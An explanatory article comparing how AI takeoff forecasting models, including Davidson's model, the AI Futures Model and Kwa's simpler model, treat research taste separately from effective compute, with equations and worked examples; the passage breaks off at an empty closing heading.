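# Research taste as a separate variable from effective compute in AI takeoff models

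## What are effective compute and research taste?

Effective compute and research taste are two quantities that forecasters use to estimate how fast artificial intelligence could improve once AI systems do AI research themselves. Effective compute combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of the training methods. Research taste is skill at choosing problems, designing and selecting experiments, and drawing conclusions from results. Most forecasting models measure progress by effective compute. The AI Futures Model, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in December 2025, also tracks research taste.

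### Takeoff and the software loop

Forecasters call the period of rapid AI improvement "takeoff", but they disagree about where it begins and ends. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, counts the years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) to AI that could automate all of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* starts later, at human-level AI, and ends at superintelligence. Davidson's median for his own interval was about three years, but his best guess for the step from human-level AI to superintelligence was less than one. The AI Futures Project usually counts from the full automation of coding to superintelligence.

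A feedback loop could make takeoff fast. AI companies employ people to find better ways of training models. If AI systems do part of that work, improvements arrive sooner, the next model does the work better, and later improvements arrive sooner still. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that even if hardware stopped improving once AI could fully automate AI research, better software alone could plausibly make progress keep accelerating.

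Part of this loop already operates. METR, an outside evaluator, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning.

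### Effective compute

Training a model takes a very large number of arithmetic operations, and "training compute" is the count of them. Two developers who spend the same training compute do not necessarily end up with equally good models, because one may have a better network design, better data or a better training procedure. Software efficiency puts a number on that difference. It is the amount of capability that AI methods get from a unit of training compute, relative to a base date. Effective compute is the product of the two:

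E = C × S

Here C is training compute and S is software efficiency, which equals 1 at the base date. In Davidson's example, one operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. With 2020 as the base date, S in 2025 would then be 10.

Suppose a developer trains one model today and a second two years from now. The second training run uses 3 times as many of the same chips for the same number of days, so C rises from 1 to 3. In the meantime, the developer's researchers also find methods that reach any level of capability with a quarter of the compute, so S rises from 1 to 4. Effective compute is then 3 × 4 = 12, so a developer with only today's methods would need 12 times the first model's training compute to match the second.

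The same 12-fold gain could have come from 12 times as many chips with no new ideas, or from methods 12 times as efficient on the original chips. This difference matters for takeoff because C depends on money, chip factories and electricity, whereas AI systems that do research can raise S directly.

Because the factors multiply, forecasters usually count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Davidson treated takeoff as a distance to cross at a certain speed. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need four orders of magnitude (10,000 times) more effective compute than AI able to do 20% of them, though he considered anything from one to eight orders plausible. In his simulation, covering four orders of magnitude took about 12 years with human effort alone, and about 5 years when partly capable AI could help with research and raise investment. A simple version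 of his calculation used growth of half an order of magnitude a year, but Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates that effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold, or one order of magnitude, a year.

Treating progress this way requires assuming, as Davidson openly states, that the old methods could have reached the same capability with some amount of compute, however large. Whether effective compute is a sufficient measure of progress is a separate dispute, discussed later.

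### What "equally capable" means

Effective compute is defined by comparing equally capable models, which requires a way to measure capability. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that effective compute has no definite value until one picks a capability metric, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, their August revision of the AI Futures Model. If a new training method needs a tenth of the compute to match the old one in mathematics but half the compute to match it in translation, software efficiency has risen tenfold by the first test and twofold by the second.

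The metric they now display by default is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It combines scores from Epoch AI's collection of 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one scale of general capability. A single benchmark measures progress poorly over several years, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%, and it hardly distinguishes between models at either extreme. Also, not every model is tested on every benchmark.

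Epoch AI addresses this problem with item response theory, a statistical method that educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes a model that places each AI system's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same numerical scale. When several systems have taken the same two benchmarks, their scores show which is harder, and enough of these overlaps make it possible to compare all the benchmarks. A system gets a higher ECI by doing well on the harder benchmarks.

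Only differences between scores on the index are meaningful, because Epoch AI chose the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. In theory, a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test, and some of the weaknesses are similar. A highly specialised model can get a low score despite being excellent in its own field, and developers can inflate their results by training towards particular benchmarks.

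In the AI Futures Model, ECI and effective compute express the same quantity on different scales. The August update makes ECI a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, so every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. The update puts ECI at 161 at that time, rising by 15 points a year.

### Where software efficiency comes from

Software efficiency rises because people, and increasingly AI systems, do research. But a steady amount of research yields slower improvement over time, because researchers tend to find the easy and obvious gains early. The remaining gains are subtler, smaller, or visible only in larger and more expensive experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that a team needs one year to double software efficiency, and each further doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. At the same pace, the team needs 18 months for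 the second doubling and 27 months for the third. To keep doubling efficiency every year, it would have to do 50% more research each year than the year before. In the software loop, AI systems get better at research while research gets harder, and it is not obvious in advance which will happen faster.

How much research a company gets done depends partly on coding labour, the work of writing, debugging and running the programs for experiments, which humans or AI systems can do. It also depends on experiment compute, the computing power the company uses to run those experiments. This is different from the C in the equation above, which counts only the computing power used to train the main model. The same chips can run experiments, train the main model or run AI workers, so using more of them for one purpose leaves fewer for the others until the company buys more.

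Coding labour and experiment compute together set experiment throughput, the rate at which the company runs experiments. Neither can substitute for the other for long. If coders become ten times as fast but the number of chips stays the same, finished programs soon have to wait for chips to run on.

Throughput doesn't measure whether the experiments were worth running, which depends on research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark that tests the taste of AI models against that of human experts, separates taste from "implementation", meaning coding, debugging and running experiments. The AI Futures Model makes a similar separation and treats taste as a multiplier on throughput.

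### Two teams with the same resources

Jaffe and Sherburn published an example task that illustrates the difference. The researcher has about 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of raw web text in nine languages and must select 500 million of them to train a small language model. The text includes news articles, forum threads, cookie notices, spam and machine translation. The score is the model's average prediction error across the nine languages, weighted equally. Mandarin has 1.47 billion tokens in the pool and Zulu only 12 million. The budget is 40 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

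Suppose two teams take this on with the same chip and equally good programmers. One team accepts the first selection that works and spends its remaining hours adjusting settings such as the learning rate. Jaffe and Sherburn found that older AI models often behaved this way on their tasks. The other team starts by giving each language an equal share, about 55.5 million tokens, and notices that this requires going through the Zulu text more than four times. To find out whether so much repetition helps, it tests a smaller share. Then it tests which kinds of junk do the most damage in each language.

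If the second team takes 20 hours to reach the score that the first team has at the end of its 40, then the second team has twice the taste by Jaffe and Sherburn's measure. A chip twice as fast would have made up the difference for the first team. Two chips of the original speed might not have, because a team that runs experiments one after another can learn from each before it designs the next.

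Taste is not a term in E = C × S. Two companies could have the same effective compute today but very different taste. The difference would become visible only over time, as one company's software efficiency rose faster than the other's.

### The parts of research taste

Jaffe and Sherburn divide taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. In the web-text task, somebody else has already picked the problem. A researcher at an AI company would first have to decide whether the choice of training text was worth a month's work or whether a change to the network design was more promising, because a team can design good experiments and still be studying an unimportant question.

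Design covers the decisions on which the two teams above differed: what to try next, what to compare it with, and when to abandon a run that is going badly.

Interpreting results is less visible, and doing it badly can waste just as much computing. Training involves chance, so two runs of the same experiment give slightly different scores. If a new selection of training text lowers the error a little, the team has to judge whether the selection is better or the run was lucky. If the team mistakes luck for progress, it will build the next several experiments on that mistake. The strongest human experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's study used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, a recent AI model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

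Jaffe and Sherburn use "experimental taste" for design and interpretation together, and their benchmark measures only these. The taste variable in the AI Futures Model also includes setting research directions.

### Milestones

The AI Futures Project uses several milestones to track takeoff. One is the Automated Coder (AC), which can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. Lifland and colleagues' August update sets the threshold at the point where the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, though it may want to keep both. An AC need not have good research taste, so humans may still decide which experiments to run.

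A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can make those decisions too. It fully automates AI research, with taste that matches the top human researcher's. In the November update by Lifland and colleagues, SAR is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Progress from AC to SAR is largely progress in taste, because coding is already automated at AC.

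The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, not only research, by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Such gaps are hard to measure, and the project calls its translation from research ability to general ability very rough.

These milestones may be close. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that SAR would arrive before 2029. By November, largely because of METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

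## Why did takeoff modellers add research taste?

The early quantitative models of takeoff had no variable for research taste. They represented the automation of research as a rising share of tasks that AI could do, and treated choosing the next experiment as one of those tasks. That works tolerably well until AI can do every task. After that the share stays at 100%, and further improvement has to come from running more AI researchers or making them better at the work. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project wanted to model this later period and came to think that the quality of research decisions would matter most in it.

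### Automation as a share of tasks

Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model for his Open Philanthropy report. At each step of the simulation, the effective compute of the largest training run determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can perform. In his best-guess scenario, AI can perform 20% of tasks after a training run equivalent to 10³² operations with 2020 methods, and all of them after one equivalent to 10³⁶. That share affects how fast software and hardware improve and how fast the economy grows, and these changes determine the effective compute for the next step.

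Suppose AI takes over half the tasks in a research project. The human researchers move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. If AI at least keeps pace on its own half, output doubles. A company can also run far more AI workers than it ever had humans, which raises output further, but the tasks that only humans can do limit the gain. Under Davidson's best guess for the strength of this limit, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. That is 2 to 8 times for half the tasks and 4 to 64 times for three quarters.

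Davidson also assumed that only machines and equipment, not humans or AI, could do certain tasks. In software research, experiment compute fills this role, so even an unlimited supply of AI researchers could not push software progress past a ceiling that depends on the number of chips.

This leaves little room for differences in the quality of research decisions. An AI either can or can't make such a decision as well as a human professional, and once it can, better software mostly means more AI labour. A researcher whose experiments are twice as informative as a colleague's would also have to count as extra labour, and compute eventually limits how much extra labour can help.

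This was a reasonable simplification for Davidson's main question, which was how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to all of them. He covered the next step, from human-level AI to superintelligence, much more briefly. He argued that AI able to do everything would raise the cognitive labour in software research more than tenfold, so the first doubling of software efficiency afterwards would take a month or less. He also listed expensive experiments among the things that could prevent this.

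Epoch AI built *GATE* (2025) to study the effects of AI on the whole economy. Here, too, more effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and it also increases the number of "digital workers" available for the tasks AI can already do. The developers acknowledge that effective compute reduces all algorithmic progress to a single dimension and misses that an improvement may help more at one scale of computing than at another. In the documentation, Epoch AI says the results assume that AI improves only through more physical computation and better algorithms. Better research decisions could presumably produce better algorithms sooner, but the model does not represent them separately.

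In GATE, the pace of software research depends on how much of the world's output is invested in it. Kokotajlo and Lifland objected to this in *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), preferring Davidson's approach, in which a company can use better software directly for more research without waiting for the economy to grow and invest. They also considered GATE's default limit on software efficiency far too low, at 10,000 times today's level compared with Davidson's trillion. Epoch AI's choices make sense if most of AI's value will come from ordinary work across the economy, as Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who both worked on GATE, have argued. But those choices make the model less useful for studying a takeoff that happens mostly inside one company.

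### A pool of possible experiments

Lifland had tried a different approach in early 2024, with a small simulation of individual experiments. This simulation seems to be the earliest takeoff model with an explicit number for taste.

In *Pseudocode for the model*, the simulation starts with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. For each one, the program draws random values for how long researchers need to design it, write the code, run it and analyse the results, and for how much it would improve the efficiency of AI algorithms. Ten research teams then work through the pool, each running up to three experiments at a time. When a team is ready to start another, it draws T candidates at random, where T is the team's taste, and picks the one with the largest expected gain for the labour it requires.

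A team with T = 1 runs whatever experiment it draws, so it has a 10% chance of running one from the best tenth of the pool. The chance is 52% with T = 7 and 88% with T = 20.

In this simulation, better AI shortens the time needed to design, code and analyse each experiment, but it does not improve T. All the teams have the same T, and Lifland's notes list varying it as something still to do. Kokotajlo and Lifland later wrote that the approach had some promise but that they had not found time to explore it in detail.

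### Taste in the AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence within about a year. Its supplement, *Takeoff Forecast*, explains the speed. It assumes that an AI able to take over all coding arrives in March 2027, and estimates how long the remaining steps would take if training compute stopped growing.

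Kokotajlo and Lifland distinguished implementing experiments from selecting them, and called the second skill either "experiment selection" or "research taste". They expected AI to master implementation first, because there is plenty of code to train on and a program is easier to check than a research decision.

They then set out four milestones. They estimated how much faster software progress would go with the AI at each milestone than with humans alone, and how many years humans alone would need to get from one milestone to the next.

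| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up over humans alone | Human-only years to the next milestone (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the company's best engineer | 5 | 4 (15% chance of none) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the work of the best human researcher | 25 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Research at a level far above the best human | 250 | 95 |
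| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than the best human | 2,000 | – |

The first two milestones were more demanding than the AI Futures Project's current versions. The company also had to be able to run 30 times as many AI workers as it had human researchers, each working 30 times as fast as the best human.

Kokotajlo and Lifland essentially divided the years humans alone would need for each stage by AI's speed-up. At 5 times human speed, four years of human work would take 0.8 years. But AI keeps improving during that work and reaches 25 times human speed by the end, so their simulation gave a median of 0.3 years. The next stage, 19 years of work for humans alone, also took about 0.3 years, and the last, 95 years of work, took 0.16. Their median for the whole takeoff was about one year, but the range was wide. Their 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence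 ran from June 2027 to after 2100.

As with AC and SAR, the first two milestones differ mostly in research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would also have the research skills needed for the second milestone. Otherwise, they thought developers might need new and perhaps much more expensive training environments, or might have to solve a scientific problem first. It is much harder to give a model a reliable training signal for choosing a good experiment than for writing a working program, which can be checked with a test.

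AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimated that a superhuman coder's research taste would be at least as good as that of the median researcher at a leading AI company. The calculations in *Takeoff Forecast* placed it typically at the 25th percentile. The two documents belong to the same project and share an author, so the difference gives some idea of how much guesswork was involved.

The speed-ups were also guesses, though Kokotajlo and Lifland used surveys where they could. They used three methods to estimate the speed-up from a superhuman AI researcher. Multiplying the speed-ups from each way such an AI could help gave 417, which they thought was too high. The other two methods gave 26 and 24, so they settled on 25.

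Research taste was part of the calculation that gave 26. Kokotajlo and Lifland first imagined speeding up every researcher at the company 30 times. Each researcher would then have only a thirtieth as much experiment compute per hour of thinking, so they extrapolated from informal polls that research would go about 7 times as fast. A larger workforce multiplied this by 3, and raising everyone to the level of the best researcher multiplied it by another 2.5. They then lowered the estimate because a workforce of near-identical AIs would share the same blind spots.

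Kokotajlo and Lifland got the factor of 2.5 from their own survey. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as the best person there than if everyone were as good as the median. Eight people replied, and the median answer was 6.25 times. For research taste alone, without engineering skill, it was 3.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that moving from today's mixed workforce to an all-best one would capture about half of the full gain.

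They reused the taste figure above the human range. By definition, a superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human by twice the gap between the median and the best, so they multiplied 3.25 by itself, got roughly 10, and raised the speed-up from 25 to 250. That tenfold increase depends on eight answers from acquaintances and on the assumption that a given improvement in skill is worth as much above the best human's level as below it.

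In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview published in August 2026, Lifland thought in retrospect that the human-only years were the biggest weakness. It is hard to know how to ask anyone for these estimates, because no researcher has had to improve on a superhuman coder without being allowed to use it, let alone on a superintelligent researcher. The 80% interval for the last step in the table ran from 2.4 years to a million years.

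### Why coding runs into a limit

In the AI 2027 forecast, a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster but research only about 5 times faster. Researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss what the results mean and decide what to try next. Once coding takes almost no time, speeding it up further barely speeds up research.

Lifland argued in an interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that even with unlimited coding labour, a company would have no more chips than before, and its researchers would be no better at choosing experiments. From memory, he put the total gain from unlimited coding labour in the AI Futures Model at roughly 15 times.

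By contrast, a company with five times better taste in the AI Futures Model gets five times as much research effort out of the same experiment compute. Lifland therefore expects that if there is a very fast takeoff, most of it will come from taste. He accepts that taste must have a limit too, but thinks it is much further away.

The distinction also matters for an objection based on Amdahl's law, which describes how much a process can speed up when part of it stays slow. Suppose implementing experiments takes half of the researchers' time and AI can't speed it up. Even if everything else took no time, the company would only work twice as fast. Some critics conclude that the slowest part of AI research will keep overall progress slow.

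Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that this confuses the speed of the work with its value. Suppose a company completes 20 experiments a month and one of them leads to a real improvement. If an AI with better taste picked 20 experiments and four led to real improvements, progress would be roughly four times as fast, even though each experiment would take just as long.

The reply seems right, since Amdahl's law limits how many experiments a company can complete, not how useful they are. But part of the argument for taste is true by definition. The modellers define taste as whatever multiplies the value of experiments, so a limit on the number of experiments doesn't apply to it. Whether an AI can actually become five or fifty times better at choosing experiments is an empirical question that can't be settled by definition.

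Kokotajlo and Lifland had a strong view, but little evidence, about how much better than humans AI could become at selecting experiments. They estimated that at the limits of intelligence, it could be at least 1,000 times better than the top humans. They saw no sign that the value of skill levels off among the best researchers, and no reason why the best existing human should be close to the best possible mind. Beyond that they relied on analogies, comparing themselves to a caveman who wades into the ocean until he can no longer stand, then guesses how deep it is miles from shore.

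The other half of the argument, that coding runs into a limit so soon, is also open to doubt. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes researchers as constantly short of compute for experiments, but points out that AI could also reduce the compute each experiment needs by making fewer mistakes and watching runs as they happen. Kokotajlo and Lifland relied on similar savings for their speed-up of 5. They reasoned that a company with plenty of coding labour could check every experiment for bugs before launch, find smaller versions that answer the same question, and give all its chips to its most important team for a while. Lifland has also noted that companies might move towards kinds of research that need less compute, a shift that the AI Futures Model leaves out.

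Some of these savings are hard to classify. Kokotajlo and Lifland credited the superhuman coder with stopping an experiment early once the result is clear, but Jaffe and Sherburn count knowing when to abandon a run as part of experimental taste. If much of what better coders do with their spare time is a matter of judgement, then models that separate coding from taste rely on a distinction that may not exist in practice.

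### A function of its own

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced estimates of how many years the research would take humans without AI. In the new model, AI's coding ability and research taste improve separately as effective compute rises, and both help to raise it further. The model also lets the company's supply of chips grow, which the AI 2027 forecast did not.

This gives taste a value at every point in the simulation, including before AC and long after SAR. In the AI 2027 forecast, taste influenced the results through the milestones and a few survey answers. With that earlier method, forecasters could estimate that a superintelligent researcher would speed up progress 250 times, but they had no separate estimate of how quickly AI taste improves on the way there, so nobody could vary it to see how the forecast changed.

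Lifland's main argument for the new approach was that it depends on things people can find out about. Employees of AI companies have at least some sense of how much better their best colleagues are than the typical one. Modellers can then estimate how quickly AI taste will improve by looking at how long AI took to go from ordinary to top human level in other skills. Both estimates are still rough. Lifland told AXRP that there was essentially no public research on how fast taste improves with general capability, probably the most important number for a fast takeoff.

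The modellers' takeoff forecast became slower when they added research taste, which is evidence against the idea that they added it to make takeoff faster. With Lifland's parameters, the December model gave a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the median in the AI 2027 forecast. He and his colleagues attributed most of the change to their new estimate of how quickly taste improves, which was lower than their earlier guesses implied. Including taste makes a very fast takeoff possible in the model, but whether one happens depends on the parameter values.

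### Counting in workers

In their 2025 paper for Forethought on the speed and size of a software intelligence explosion, Davidson and Houlden model the same feedback loop without a variable for taste. They convert every improvement in AI into a number of parallel workers. If a new method lets a company run twice as many copies of an AI on the same chips, its workforce doubles. If the method instead makes each AI smarter, they count the improvement as the number of extra copies of the old AI that would have been just as useful.

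The outcome then depends largely on a single number, r, which is how many times the workforce doubles each time cumulative research doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling comes faster than the last, even with no new chips. The advantage of this approach is that researchers have measured for years how much less compute newer methods need to match older results, whereas there were few measurements of research taste in 2025. Economists are also used to treating labour as a countable input.

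The weak point is treating cleverer workers as equivalent to more workers. The AI Futures Project's forecasters call parallel workers a much less natural unit than the quality of research taste. If one outstanding researcher can find the right experiment and a typical researcher can't, hiring ten typical researchers may not help, particularly if they share the same chips. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's chess example, Magnus Carlsen could study the game for billions of years and still not play as well as the best computer programs, so no amount of extra human effort would match them.

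They had the same worry about measurements of efficiency. It is fairly easy to measure how little compute today's methods need to match a model from 2015, but much harder to estimate how much compute 2015 methods would need to match today's models, and no amount might be enough. Davidson doubled his estimate of r to allow for new capabilities, but Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this adjustment was far too small.

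Their own estimate of r was about 4, compared with Davidson's best guess of 2 in 2022 and 1.2 in his later work. They assumed that building an AI as good as the median researcher at a leading company takes ten years' worth of human research, and that matching the best researcher takes five more. Going from 10 to 15 years of total research is about 0.6 of a doubling. Over the same period, they expected the speed-up from AI to grow about fivefold, or 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives roughly 4.

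But if the second stage took ten years instead of five, total research would double exactly once and r would be 2.3, close to what Davidson believed in 2022. So a large part of the disagreement depended on one guess about how long humans would need to close the gap between a median researcher and the best. Measuring in taste makes that guess explicit without making it more reliable.

### Leaving taste out

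Thomas Kwa of METR went in the opposite direction in February 2026. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, which he found too many to understand easily, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* uses eight. The amount of research a company does at any time is

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

Here L is human labour, f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, and C is the company's compute. The exponents α and ζ set how quickly the benefits of additional labour and compute diminish. When AI has automated half of the tasks, people can put twice as much labour into each remaining task, and when it has automated 99%, they can put in 100 times as much.

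If α is 0.25, which is within Kwa's range, 100 times as much labour per task makes research only about 3 times as fast with the same compute. So in Kwa's model, too, a shortage of compute limits how much coding labour can speed up research. Unlike the AI Futures Model, Kwa's model has no way around the shortage except more chips.

Kwa regards the early stages of research taste as continuous with the planning involved in coding, and he ignores the later stages. Modelling taste separately would have needed about six more parameters. He also assumed, to be conservative, that AI never automates quite 100% of the work. His median date for 99% automation was in 2032, which now looks late because, by November 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027.

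Because the model is simple, a reader can check all of it in a few minutes. Kwa found that only two parameters had much effect on his dates: how quickly AI research gets harder, and how quickly greater capability turns into automation. He pointed out that in the AI Futures Model, changing one uncertain assumption about growth in the length of tasks AI can do was enough to move AC from 2028 to 2049. He could also show that very large effects don't depend on superhuman taste, since research output rose by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035 without it in most of his simulations.

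Kwa acknowledges that his model can't forecast takeoff. Once AI does nearly all the tasks, the only thing left to improve is how well it does them, and his equation has no term for that. If superhuman taste makes AI research many times more efficient, progress after SAR could be much faster than in his simulations.

His view of early taste may matter more than the missing term. If choosing experiments is largely the same skill as planning a big programming project, an AI that can replace all of a company's coders should already choose experiments fairly well. AC and SAR would then arrive close together, as in the case Kokotajlo and Lifland had given a 15% chance.

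## How does research taste enter the AI Futures Model?

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates AI progress from today to the limits of intelligence using the same equations throughout, and they form a feedback loop. Effective compute determines how much of the coding AI can do and how good its research taste is. Coding automation, research taste and experiment compute together determine how much useful research a project does. That research raises software efficiency, which increases effective compute.

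The modellers based only some of the parameters on data and describe the rest as intuitive guesses. Most of the values below are the defaults from December 2025, some of which the modellers have since changed slightly.

### From effective compute to coding labour

The model divides coding into a very large number of tasks, some of which AI can take over earlier than others. The share that AI can do is

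f = 1.05 / (1 + (E₀ / E)^v), up to a maximum of 1

where E is effective compute, E₀ is the level at which AI can do about half the tasks, and v sets how quickly the share rises. This is a logistic (S-shaped) curve. An ordinary one would approach 100% without ever reaching it, so there would always be some coding that humans did better. The modellers found that unrealistic and let the curve head for 105%, which means that it crosses 100% at a finite level of effective compute. Thomas Kwa of METR calls the figure of 105% somewhat arbitrary.

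Two estimates determine the curve: how much AI speeds up coding today, and how much effective compute an AC needs. In December the modellers estimated the second from METR's "time horizon" trend, which tracks the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human. But it is unclear how long a task an AI would have to complete before it could replace a whole coding staff. Since August 2026 the modellers have given more weight to a different trend, the growth of the coding speed-up.

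AI doesn't stop improving at a task once it can do it. The labour that goes into task i is

Gᵢ = Hᵢ + ηᵢ × Aᵢ

where Hᵢ is human labour, Aᵢ is the computing power that runs AI coders on the task, and ηᵢ is the amount of labour the project gets from each unit of that computing power. Until effective compute reaches the level the task requires, ηᵢ is zero. After that it grows as a power of effective compute. The simulation spreads people and AI coders over the tasks in whatever way gets the most done.

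Total coding labour L combines all the tasks:

L = (average of Gᵢ^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ), with θ = −2

The exponent θ determines how far extra labour on one task can make up for a shortage on another. With θ = 1 the tasks would be interchangeable, and with a very negative θ the slowest task would limit the overall pace. At θ = −2, extra labour can compensate only a little.

Suppose AI takes over half of the tasks and does them so fast that they no longer slow the work. Each remaining task then gets twice as much human labour. The automated half adds almost nothing to the average, so L = (0.5 × 2^−2)^(−1/2) = 2.8. If doing more of one task could not make up for doing less of another, as Kwa assumes in his simpler model, L would be 2. If AI takes over 90% of the tasks, L is about 32, compared with 10 in Kwa's model.

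A project can't use all of this extra labour effectively, because coders who work in parallel have to coordinate and wait for one another. The model therefore raises L to the power λ, which is about 0.5, so four times as many coders contribute as much as the original team working twice as fast. In the example, the 2.8 shrinks to 1.7 and the 32 to 5.6. The model applies the same penalty to AI coders as to humans, although AIs might coordinate better, and the modellers agree that ideally the penalties would differ.

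### Experiment throughput

Coding labour and experiment compute together give experiment throughput, X:

X = (w × K^(ζρ) + (1 − w) × L^(λρ))^(1/ρ)

K is experiment compute, and the exponent ζ, about 0.65, gives it diminishing returns. Doubling K multiplies its contribution by only 2^0.65, or about 1.57, even before accounting for any shortage of coders. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of compute, and ρ, about −0.155, sets how easily labour and compute can replace each other.

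This is a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, which economists use to model many kinds of production. Because ρ is slightly below zero, compute and coding labour are weak complements. More of one makes the other more useful, but if one stays fixed, increasing the other can raise throughput only up to a ceiling.

If ρ were zero, the formula would become K^(wζ) × L^((1−w)λ), which has no ceiling. Kwa uses this simpler form, known as Cobb–Douglas, and points out that zero is within the modellers' plausible range for ρ. He asked Lifland why the modellers hadn't used it too, and recalls that Lifland thought it implausible that infinite compute could bring infinite progress without more labour.

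Kwa replied that he did not find the idea so implausible, since developers with infinite compute might reach superintelligence in days or weeks and then take only months to find algorithms that would otherwise take humans billions of years. He also expected the ratio of labour to compute to change by only a factor of 10 to 100 in the period that matters, too little for the choice of formula to make much difference.

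### Doubling each input

Research effort, R, is throughput multiplied by the project's research taste, T:

R = T × X

An illustrative example shows how differently the three inputs behave. Set coding labour, experiment compute and taste all to 1 at the start, so that throughput and research effort are also 1. Set w to 0.657. If coding labour then becomes unlimited, the labour term in the formula for X shrinks to zero, because its exponent is negative, and

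X = 0.657^(1/−0.155) = 0.657^(−6.45) ≈ 15

which matches Lifland's rough figure for the most that coding alone could contribute.

Now double the number of coders, leaving everything else the same:

L^(λρ) = 2^(0.5 × −0.155) = 2^(−0.0775) = 0.948

X = (0.657 + 0.343 × 0.948)^(−6.45) = 0.982^(−6.45) ≈ 1.12

Research effort rises by about 12%. If the project doubles its experiment compute instead:

K^(ζρ) = 2^(0.65 × −0.155) = 2^(−0.101) = 0.933

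X = (0.657 × 0.933 + 0.343)^(−6.45) = 0.956^(−6.45) ≈ 1.34

That is a gain of about 34%. Doubling taste leaves X at 1 and raises R from 1 to 2, a gain of 100%.

| Input | Gain in research effort from doubling it | Increase needed to double research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Coding labour | 12% | 94 times |
| Experiment compute | 34% | 5.3 times |
| Research taste | 100% | 2 times |

Throughput also rises very slowly towards its ceiling of 15. Ten times as much coding labour raises it to 1.45, a hundred times as much to 2.0, and a million times as much only to 5.2. In practice, automated coding would therefore speed up a project by much less than 15-fold unless it increased coding labour by more than a factor of a million.

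The same numbers support Kwa's second reply to Lifland. With Kwa's formula and the same weights, a hundred times as much coding labour would raise throughput to 2.2 instead of 2.0. The two formulas differ seriously only at extremes, such as a million times as much labour, which gives 10.7 instead of 5.2.

The modellers were very unsure about the ceiling, with a 90% interval from 2 to 201 times. If the other exponents stay the same, a ceiling of 2 would reduce the gain from doubling coding labour to 3.5%, while the gain from doubling experiment compute would be 50%. A ceiling of 201 would raise the gain from doubling coding labour to 21%, the same as the gain from doubling experiment compute. Removing the penalty for parallel work (λ = 1) while keeping the ceiling at 15 would raise the gain from doubling coding labour to 26%. In all these cases, doubling either input would still help much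 less than doubling taste.

The 100% figure for taste doesn't depend on the parameters, because taste is defined as a multiplier. The figure doesn't measure how hard taste is to double.

### Two ways to define a doubling of taste

Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by the experiment compute it saves, so they treat doubling taste as equivalent to doubling experiment compute. In the AI Futures Model, however, doubling experiment compute is worth much less than doubling taste.

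Part of the difference is that Jaffe and Sherburn mean serial compute, such as a chip that runs twice as fast provides, whereas companies mostly add compute by buying more chips and running more experiments in parallel.

The gain in research effort also depends on how the better researcher saves compute. If she finds the answer with half as many experiments, she also needs only half as much code, so it makes sense to double all of throughput. If she runs the same number of experiments but halves the size of each, the project still needs as much code as before. In the model, that is closer to doubling experiment compute. TasteVal's compute budget counts only the hours when the chip is busy, so its headline measure doesn't distinguish between these cases. In the example above, a compute multiplier of 2 might therefore correspond to anywhere from about 34% to 100% more research effort.

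### AI taste on a human scale

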